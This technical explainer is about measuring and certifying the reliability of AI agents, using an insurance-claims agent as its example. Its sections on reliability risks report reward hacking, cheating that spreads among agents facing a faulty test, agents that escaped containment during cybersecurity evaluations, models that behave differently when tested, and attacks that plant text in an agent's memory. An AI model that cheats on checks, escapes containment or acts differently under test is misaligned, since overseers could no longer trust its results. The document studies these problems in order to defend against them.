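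At a 5% target, CROP kept 97.2% of steps on the arithmetic problems, compared with 95.8% for a rule that accepts or rejects whole traces. On GSM8K, the figures were 81.6% and 77.9%, a difference within the margins of error. Like a wrong-action rate, the 5% is a share of all traces, so the error rate among the parts CROP keeps can be higher. CROP also examines traces only after they are complete, so a claims agent would have to finish its reasoning and wait for the verifier before paying anyone.

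### How long a task can an agent complete?

When nobody has divided a task into steps, its length can substitute for the number of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent may finish them in much less than two hours.

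To measure the horizons, METR runs each agent about six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts the probability of success from how long a task takes a human. The horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's 80% horizon for the same model as 25 minutes.

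METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on METR's choice of method and on any broken tasks. If scoring mistakes made 2% of the short tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98% on them. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the other two, but a deployer can't work out its current length from that rate.

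A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks the agent nearly always completes and tasks it nearly always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each task was probably run only about six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of success would pass all six runs more than half the time. Still, retrying helps less when results are split this way. Three attempts would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 87.5% if every task were a coin toss, but only to 62.5% if a third were coin tosses and the rest were split evenly between certain successes and certain failures.

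### Does the risk of failure stay constant during a task?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a human. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, this is called a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and their half-life corresponds to the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

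The model describes a task as a long chain of small parts, all of which must succeed. Ord took its good fit to METR's data as a sign that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% for tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply about 6% for 12-hour tasks, but the observed rate was above 20%. Ord pointed out that this slower decline could also come from averaging over people of different ability.

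In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard for agents as well. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data. It adds one parameter, k, to the constant-hazard model:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Every model Hamilton examined had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and newer models had much the same k as older ones. For people, k was about 0.37.

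A lower k makes an agent better than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks beyond its 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. High reliability therefore requires much shorter tasks. The horizon for a success probability p is

T_p = T₅₀ × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k).

For p = 0.99, the fraction in brackets is 0.0145. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 0.0145 × 10 hours, or about 9 minutes. With k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 30 seconds.

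METR's own curve, the log-logistic, gives a third result. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6, so the odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 each time the task length doubles. The table shows the results of all three curves for the agent with the 10-hour horizon.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.6 |
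|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 90% | 91 minutes | 26 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 12 seconds |

With these typical values, the Weibull and log-logistic horizons differ about sixfold at 99%. Ord reports a twentyfold difference for the curves fitted to METR's data. The log-logistic fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible beforehand. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

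The Weibull curve is also doubtful for very short tasks. With k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, it implies that people are 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than 0.06 seconds. Nobody timed people on tasks that short, and the professionals METR hired can surely do some one-minute tasks correctly 99 times in 100.

A falling hazard doesn't prove that agents become safer as they work, either. As Ord noted in the earlier paper, a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the hazard is constant within each task. The hard tasks account for most of the early failures, so the runs that survive are mostly on easy ones. This explanation is plausible for GPT-5, which always completed some tasks and never completed others.

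The hazard also does not seem constant in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the hazard were constant, doubling the length should square the success rate, giving 21% for the longer tasks. With k = 0.6 it would be 31%. In March, the estimates were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, where a constant hazard predicts 5%. A mixture could again be responsible, since the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

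For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, the constant hazard model predicts 97.7% accuracy on claims that take an adjuster 20 minutes, the log-logistic 95.0% and the Weibull 91.4%. These correspond to 23, 50 and 86 wrong decisions a day. The insurer's own test, with 4 errors in 100, is compatible with all three predictions, but it is better evidence than any of them because it used real claims. METR warns that horizons differ greatly between fields and that its tasks are tidier than most paid work.

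Longer horizons don't make the problem easier to study either. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November its researchers published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on these when the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks help to locate the 50% horizon of strong models, but measuring a 99% horizon requires many short tasks.

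### A thousand decisions a day

Even a very reliable agent makes mistakes regularly if it makes enough decisions. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day at 99.9% accuracy averages one error a day. If errors are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.999^1000, or 37%, and about one day in 12 has three or more. About one week in 1,100 would have no errors. The agent would have to be right 99.995% of the time for 95% of days to be error-free. Whether the insurer needs that accuracy depends on how many errors a year it can tolerate.

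Deliberate shortcuts add up in the same way. The startup Gray Swan measured how often agents reward hack, which means passing an automated check by cheating instead of doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% over 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 4.1%. If every claim gave an agent a similar chance to cheat, these rates would mean 8 and 41 cheated claims a day. Most claims probably don't, but Gray Swan notes that agents get such chances many times a day in ordinary work.

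The average number of errors is the same whether or not they are independent, but the bad days can be much worse. An agent that gets every claim wrong on one day in 1,000, and none on the others, also averages one error a day. A less extreme case is a form with a new layout that makes the agent misread the date of loss on every claim that uses it. If ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two of a day's N claims, and p is the error rate, the variance of the daily count is

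N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If its errors are independent, the agent with 96% accuracy makes 40 a day, give or take 12. With a correlation of 0.01 between errors, the margin grows to 41, and a day with 80 errors is no longer surprising. If the errors in the insurer's test were equally correlated, its 100 claims would contain about as much information as 50 independent ones. The conformal average would still hold, because it requires only exchangeability, but the exact binomial bound of 8.9% would not.

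### Copies that share the same weaknesses

An insurer that handles 1,000 claims a day will probably run many copies of one model, and it could have three of them vote on each claim. If each copy erred independently on 4% of claims, the majority would be wrong on about 0.5%, or five claims a day. If all three erred on the same claims, the majority would still be wrong on 40. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency scores help distinguish these cases, since they show whether repeated runs fail on the same tasks.

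The same model can get different results even on very similar questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. The drop came from inconsistency, since these models could solve every family at least some of the time.

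These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues began with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. An insurer whose agent examines photographs of damage would have more reason to worry than one whose agent reads only typed forms. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models improved significantly on the test over six months.

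Using models from different companies helps, but less than it would if the models failed independently. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, gave eight models three attempts at each of 2,876 items. All eight failed all three times on 461 of them, or 16%. With independent failures, that would happen only if each model failed all three attempts on about 80% of the items. Much of the overlap comes from items that are hard for every model, especially counting items, 62% of which none could solve. A second model is least useful on these items, where the first most needs checking.

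### Cheating that spreads between agents

Copies can also start to fail together because they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass them all. Its instructions were not to write code that singled out test cases, and to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

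Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. When agents shared a record of their teammates' programs and saw a cheat that the system had labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The label explains part of the effect. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents could still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

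Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled programs of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share at 12%. On a second problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated.

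The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's tests. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so nobody knows how readily shortcuts would spread among agents that decide claims.

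For gpt-5.6-luna, though, an error rate measured on agents working alone would have been badly wrong for the same agents in a team. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work during testing. If an insurer's agents can look up how other copies decided similar claims, the insurer should make those records available when it runs its 100 test claims. Some of the records should show a copy skipping a required check and the payment still going through.

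## Why can a valid certificate fail to make a deployment safe?

A reliability certificate applies to one version of an agent, one stream of cases and one way of marking decisions. The insurer can compute it correctly and still run an unsafe system if the claims change, if a developer updates the agent, or if the adjuster's marks miss the errors that do the most damage. Fraudsters can also search for claims the agent gets wrong.

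### New kinds of claims

Suppose the agent is right on 95% of claims like those in its test. After launch, 5% of claims are of a kind the test didn't include, such as fires started by home batteries, and the agent gets half of those right. Its accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 92.75%, so it makes more than 70 wrong decisions a day instead of 50. The insurer may not notice for a while, because nobody checks most live decisions. With a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, an adjuster would need to check about 650 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

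Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a general limit on how much coverage conformal prediction can lose when the cases aren't exchangeable:

lost coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the tester gives to calibration claim i in advance, and ordinary conformal prediction sets every weight to 1. The term dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the scores would change if claim i were swapped with the new claim. It is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. If the claims are exchangeable, swapping does not change the distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and no coverage is lost.

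For independent claims, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of claim i and the new claim. That distance is 5% in the battery example, so the bound allows a loss of up to 9.9 percentage points. This is pessimistic, because all 100 test claims came from the same distribution and a simpler argument then limits the loss to 5 points. If the agent got every battery claim wrong, the actual loss would be 4.75 points.

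The insurer can't calculate this limit before launch, because it doesn't know how far the new claims will differ from the old ones. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for cases that bear no resemblance to the calibration data. A small shift also matters more when the target is strict. If coverage falls one percentage point short, a system permitted to miss 5% of cases misses 6%, but one permitted to miss 0.1% misses 1.1%, which is 11 times the permitted rate.

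### Reweighting the old claims

If only the mix of familiar claims changes, the insurer can correct its accuracy estimate. In the earlier example, the agent gets 99% of routine claims and 69% of complicated ones right, and 10% of claims are complicated. If a stormy month raises that share to 30%, the agent's accuracy falls from 96% to 90%. The insurer can estimate the new accuracy from its old test by weighting each claim by the ratio of its type's new frequency to its old frequency, which is 3 for complicated claims and about 0.78 for routine ones.

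Tibshirani and colleagues built this kind of reweighting into conformal prediction in 2019. Reweighting requires accurate ratios and assumes that the right decision for a given claim hasn't changed. It also makes the estimate noisier, since the reweighted test carries about as much information as 69 equally weighted claims. It can't help with the battery fires, because the test contains no battery-fire claims.

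Barber and colleagues instead give recent cases more weight, which doesn't require knowing how the cases have changed. Suppose each claim gets 1% less weight than the one after it, and the claims changed suddenly k marked claims ago. Coverage then falls by at most 0.99^k. This bound is still 37 percentage points after 100 marked claims, and drops to 5 points after about 300.

They tested the method with a 90% target on simulated data and on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. The last column of the table shows the results of also giving recent cases more weight when fitting the prediction model.

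| Data | Ordinary conformal prediction | Recent cases weighted | Model also weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulation with gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity records | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Same electricity records, shuffled | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

Shuffling the electricity records restored the ordinary method's coverage, so the loss came from changes over time and not from something unusual about the data.

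In another experiment, Barber and colleagues predicted how vote counts in the 2020 US presidential election would differ from those of 2016. They calibrated on counties in the Eastern time zone, which tend to report early, and ordinary conformal prediction covered the result in only 74.3% of the other counties. The insurer could make a similar mistake by calibrating on the first claims to close, since simple claims usually close sooner.

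### Correcting the threshold after each mistake

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), gives the right long-run coverage with no assumptions about how the cases arise. In a common version, the range for claim t is the agent's payment plus or minus q_t dollars. After someone has established the right payment, the tester updates the range by the rule

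q_(t+1) = q_t + η(e_t − α),

where e_t is 1 if the range missed the right payment and 0 if it didn't, and η is the step size. With α = 5% and a step size of $100, each miss adds $95 to q and each hit subtracts $5, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

If the agent's payments are never off by more than B dollars, the total number of misses stays within (B + η)/η of its target. With B = $10,000, that allows up to 101 misses above the target, whether the insurer has decided 1,000 claims or 100,000. The miss rate over the first 100 days therefore can't exceed 5.1%, but it could be as high as 15.1% on the first day.

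This guarantee controls only a long-run average, so it doesn't limit the chance of error on the next decision. A method could satisfy it by giving a range that includes every possible payment for 19 of every 20 claims and an empty range for the other. Like any average guarantee, it also allows a miss on every urgent claim. If an adjuster has to work out the right payment for every claim so that the threshold can adapt, the agent saves the insurer little work.

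Larger steps make the long-run average more exact but the individual ranges less stable. With a step size of $1,000, the number of misses stays within 11 of its target, but each miss adds $950 to q. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that part of this trade-off is unavoidable. Even a method with exactly 95% coverage on every claim would miss about 500 times in 10,000, with chance variation of about 44 either way. To stay within 11 of 500, a method has to make its ranges too narrow after a lucky period and too wide after an unlucky one.

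The long-run requirement does this kind of damage only when it is too strict. If the permitted gap between the miss rate and its target shrinks no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of cases, a method can meet the requirement on any data and, on stable data, keep its coverage from case to case about as accurate as ordinary conformal prediction does. If the gap has to shrink faster, no method can do both. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size makes the gap shrink like 1/T, so on stable data its coverage from case to case is less accurate than that of ordinary conformal prediction.

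*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later method that adapts to shifts of unknown size and has bounds that also apply to short periods. But turning those bounds into a statement about coverage at a particular moment requires an assumption about how smoothly coverage varies with the threshold.

### Controlling decisions instead of ranges

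*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of correction directly to decisions. A setting λ determines how boldly the agent acts. After each decision, the method changes λ by η(ε − loss), where ε is the average loss the user will accept and η controls the size of the change. The agent becomes more cautious after a loss above ε and bolder after a loss below it. For the claims agent, λ could determine how confident the agent has to be before it decides a claim without an adjuster.

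The average loss over t decisions is at most ε plus a term that shrinks like 1/t. This bound holds for any pattern of data, but only if some cautious setting is sure to bring the average loss below ε within a fixed number of steps. The insurer has such a setting if the agent can hand every claim to a person. A robot moving through a crowd might not have one, since it can't always get out of the way in time.

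Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller in a simulation where a robot crossed an area among pedestrians whose movements came from recorded video. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. The table shows some of the results.

| Robot's planner | Time to cross | Average distance | Smallest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
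| Controller, step size 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Controller, step size 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
| Always cautious | Never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

Even the robot that ignored people kept an average distance of more than four metres, because most of the time nobody was near it. With the smaller step size, the controller met its target comfortably, but the robot still hit someone. Larger step sizes prevented collisions in this scene, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this in other scenes. A loss function that records collisions would at least measure the right thing, though a bound on its long-run average would still allow some.

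### Agents that change the claims they receive

An agent's decisions can change the cases it sees later. If customers learn that the agent pays claims under $1,000 without asking for photographs, more of them will claim $990. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Developers usually respond by retraining the model on newer data, which changes the model's decisions and then the data again. The process is stable if it reaches a model that is already the best for the data it produces.

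Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, calculate what coverage a developer can guarantee at such a stable point. They measure the strength of the feedback by a number L, defined by

distance between the two data distributions ≤ L × distance between the two models.

In the lending example, a bank lends to everyone above a credit score cut-off, and having a loan changes a person's probability of repaying. L is the size of that change multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score. It is large if loans have a strong effect or if many applicants have similar scores.

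If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the target coverage and informative prediction sets in every situation with that much feedback. Collecting more data doesn't help, because each new version of the model can shift the data by as much as the developer has just learned. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but requires more data. Suppose L is 0.9 and the developer's estimate is off by one point. That error shifts the data by 0.9 points, which shifts the next model, and so on, for a total error of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points. To compensate, the original estimate has to be ten times as accurate, which takes about 100 times as much data. If L is 0.5, it takes about four times as much.

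Mahrous and Di Pietro also simulated borrowers who adapt to a credit scoring model, using real credit data. With ordinary conformal prediction calibrated on old records, coverage fell well below the 90% target as the borrowers adapted more strongly. Retraining the model and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but with wider ranges.

The result is hard to apply to a particular company. The guarantee holds only at the stable point, once retraining no longer changes the model. The value of L also depends on the units used to measure the distance between models. If the bank expresses its cut-off on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, L becomes 100 times smaller, although the applicants behave exactly as before. An insurer therefore can't simply estimate its own L and check whether it is below 1. The data may also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially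 Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies both kinds of change together and works out when repeated retraining can keep up.

Feedback is easier to correct for when the developer knows exactly how the algorithm chooses its next cases. In protein design, for example, a model learns from measured proteins and then proposes new ones to measure. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) covers the case where the training data influence which proteins come next but the relation between a protein and its properties stays the same.

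Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, go further and prove that conformal prediction can in theory be extended to any data distribution. But in general the tester would have to know the probability of the data in every possible order, and 101 claims have about 10^160 orders. They therefore derive practical versions for particular kinds of feedback. In conference slides on the same work, Stanton, Liu and colleagues report that their method maintained coverage over several rounds of simulated protein design. An insurer has less information, because it doesn't know the rule by which customers respond to its agent.

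### After an update

The insurer's certificate applies only to the exact system that was tested, including its model, instructions, tools and settings. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend documenting every change to these and retesting whatever the change affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. When an agent modifies itself, each lasting change should be treated as a new version and documented and retested in the same way.

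A system can also go wrong without any change to the model. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that finds an outdated procedure, presents it as current and leads a technician to do the wrong thing, even though no individual component has failed. The claims agent could make the same kind of mistake if the insurer changes its policy terms and leaves the old ones in the database.

Retesting on the same 100 claims gets less informative each time. If a developer rewrites the instructions to fix the agent's four errors, those claims are no longer a fair test of the new version. Picking the best of several versions causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer tries ten versions that are each right 93% of the time. If their test results are independent, there is an 83% chance at least one will get 96 or more of the 100 claims right. The insurer can use the old claims to choose a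 version, but it needs new claims to certify that version.

Gao, Wang and Yu's *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a way to monitor agents between tests. The researchers collected 18 signals about 50 agents every hour and used conformal prediction to forecast a range for each agent's quality score. After a new release, adaptive conformal inference widened the ranges by 35%, then narrowed them as new data arrived. The ranges contained the actual score 80.4% of the time on average, close to the target, and between 72% and 90% of the time for nine agents in ten.

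An insurer could do the same by sending more claims to adjusters after an update and fewer once it has graded enough new decisions. But Gao and colleagues' ranges cover forecasts of a quality score, not an agent's decisions. An agent's score could rise after a release while its decisions on urgent claims got worse.

### Claims designed to fool the agent

A certificate based on randomly chosen claims doesn't apply to claims that an attacker chooses. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Once a fraudster finds a fake receipt that works, they can keep using it, and the agent's error rate on those claims may be close to 100%.

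Some certificates do cover deliberate changes to an input. In certified robustness, a developer proves that no change smaller than some radius can alter a model's answer. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and uses the model's most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the radius is

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. In practice, the developer uses cautious estimates of both probabilities.

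Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such certificates don't make a model secure. The radius is a minimum distance an input must move before the answer changes, but the answer may already be wrong. Their example is a model that ignores its input and gives one particular answer with probability 0.75. If there are two possible answers, the formula gives every input a radius of about 0.67σ, although the model is useless. An input that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate. Attackers who can see the certificates can use them to work out where to look for a successful attack.

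The mathematics still helps against an attacker who can make only small changes of the kind it covers. It would protect the insurer against someone who alters a few pixels in a photograph to change the agent's answer, but not against someone who sends an unaltered photograph of another person's car.

The attacker may not need to submit a claim. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers influenced an agent's later actions by planting text in its memory or in documents it looks up. They recommend specifying an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's but restricting its permissions as if it couldn't be trusted. Software outside the agent should enforce those limits so that the agent can't waive them. The insurer could also limit the number of attempts. If a customer can submit only five claims before someone investigates, an attack with a 1% success rate per claim has a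 4.9% chance of working at least once.

### When the marks are wrong

Errors in a test's answer key can make an agent look better or worse than it is. According to Princeton's *Benchmark*, the 24 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out of their τ-bench test have known faults in their grading or instructions. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the airline's rules allow compensation for a delay only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wants to do neither, but the answer key requires the agent to issue a $150 certificate anyway, so an agent that follows the rules fails the task.

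Other faults include wrong passenger details and trips on dates that have already passed, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 remaining tasks. The best accuracy on those 26 tasks is 83.1%, compared with 58.8% on all 50. The faulty tasks may also have been harder, so the faults may not explain the whole difference.

A benchmark's answer key can still contain errors after a review. *SALUS* (2026) checked BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn ordinary questions into database queries. In a random sample of 200 tasks, 68 were wrong. BIRD's team had changed 21 of those in a November 2025 update but left the other 47 unchanged. To score 95% on the original tasks, a system would have had to match many of the faulty answers.

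The insurer can allow for its adjuster's mistakes, because the agent's true error rate is at most the rate at which the adjuster marks its decisions as wrong plus the rate at which the adjuster's marks are mistaken. Suppose a more senior adjuster checks 59 randomly chosen marks and finds no mistakes. The insurer can then be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the marks are mistaken. Adding this to the earlier bound of 8.9% puts the true error rate below 13.9%, with at least 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong. This works only if the senior adjuster doesn't make the same mistakes.

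Even correct marks can miss harmful behaviour. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls a test's outcome valid if the agent passes exactly when it has completed the task. The claims agent might pay the right amount but also send the customer's medical records to a repair shop, and an adjuster who looks only at the payment would mark the decision right. Pan and colleagues therefore count privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and broken rules as failures, even if the final result is correct.

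### A few errors can do most of the damage

Suppose that 39 of the agent's 40 daily errors are overpayments of $20, and the other is a wrongful refusal that costs a family $50,000. The refusal causes more than 98% of the damage. Because it happens only once in 1,000 claims, about 90% of random tests of 100 claims won't include one. Those tests would show average damage of less than $1 per claim, although the true average is about $51.

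Larger random tests help only slowly, so it makes sense to look for severe errors directly. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) does this for air traffic control, where pilots repeat instructions back to the controller and someone has to notice any mistakes. Its test has 1,000 exchanges: 300 correct, 300 with high-risk errors, 300 with critical errors and 100 with extreme errors. This makes it possible to measure how often a system misses the worst errors. But a system's overall score on the test doesn't estimate its accuracy in a real control tower, where the mix of exchanges would be different.

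An agent's riskiest steps are usually those that change something. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' actions with correct solutions to τ-bench tasks, separating actions that change the database, such as cancelling a booking, from those that only look something up. Changes made up 14% to 18% of all steps. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, one extra or missing change compared with the correct solution reduced the odds of success by 96%, while one extra or missing lookup reduced them by 19%. An 80% chance of success would drop to about 14% in the first case and 76% in the second. Part of the difference comes from the grading, because τ-bench checks the final state of the database, which lookups don't change.

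One system asks the user to confirm each action that changes something, about one step in six. It also reminds the agent of the rules and removes outdated material from its context. On the airline tasks, it raised success rates in relative terms by 28% for the open-weight model Qwen3-Thinking and 9% for Claude. The users in these tests were simulated, so unlike real people, they couldn't get tired of confirming actions.

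The insurer can also limit the damage without predicting how often errors will happen. If its payment software blocks any automatic payment above $5,000, the agent can't overpay by more than $5,000 on a single payment. If only a person can refuse a claim for a destroyed home, the agent can't make the $50,000 mistake on its own. Rabanser and colleagues found that safety-critical fields set separate targets for catastrophic failures instead of including them in an overall error rate.

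### Agents that behave differently in tests

An agent can also do harm during testing. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 reports, including ones by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, on cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment or used an available network connection to affect real systems. The agents kept acting beyond the test environment when they should have stopped, and Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that oversight of the environment was also weak.

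During these evaluations, the usual safeguards were weakened or switched off. The rate of bad behaviour in the tests therefore doesn't show how often it would happen in normal use, where the safeguards are on but the agent also meets many situations the tests didn't include. A test that records only whether an agent completed its task could also count a run as a success when the agent completed it by ignoring a restriction.

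Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. If the insurer's agent noticed that its test claims were a year old, it might handle them differently from new ones, which would undermine exchangeability even if the insurer had chosen the test claims at random. The insurer can reduce this difference by letting the agent propose decisions on new claims as they arrive, while adjusters make the real ones. After launch, the insurer can audit a random sample of the agent's decisions, selected after the agent has made them so that it can't tell in advance which ones the insurer will check.

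## Can a very low failure rate be demonstrated?

Suppose the insurer wants to show that its agent wrongly refuses fewer than one claim in 1,000. The best result a random test can give is no wrongful refusals at all, so the insurer needs to know how many claims the agent must get through without one. An agent with a failure rate of p gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The insurer can claim a rate below p with confidence 1 − δ once this probability has fallen to δ, which takes

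n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

cases, rounded up. This is the exact binomial bound for a test with no errors.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. At 95% confidence, n is therefore roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Conversely, after n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

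| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free cases, 95% confidence | Failure-free cases, 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test at 1,000 claims a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 | 1.4 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 8,200 years |

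The insurer receives 2,995 claims in three days, but someone has to mark them, which takes about 1,000 hours at 20 minutes per claim. Marking 29,956 claims takes about 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one adjuster's work.

An agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails once in 2,000 claims, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 claims without a failure. For a 95% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 58,000 claims.

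For software that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of cases. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is 10^-9 per hour. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years.

### What a single failure costs

If the agent fails once, the insurer needs 4,742 cases in total instead of 2,995 to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the number rises from 4,603 to 6,636.

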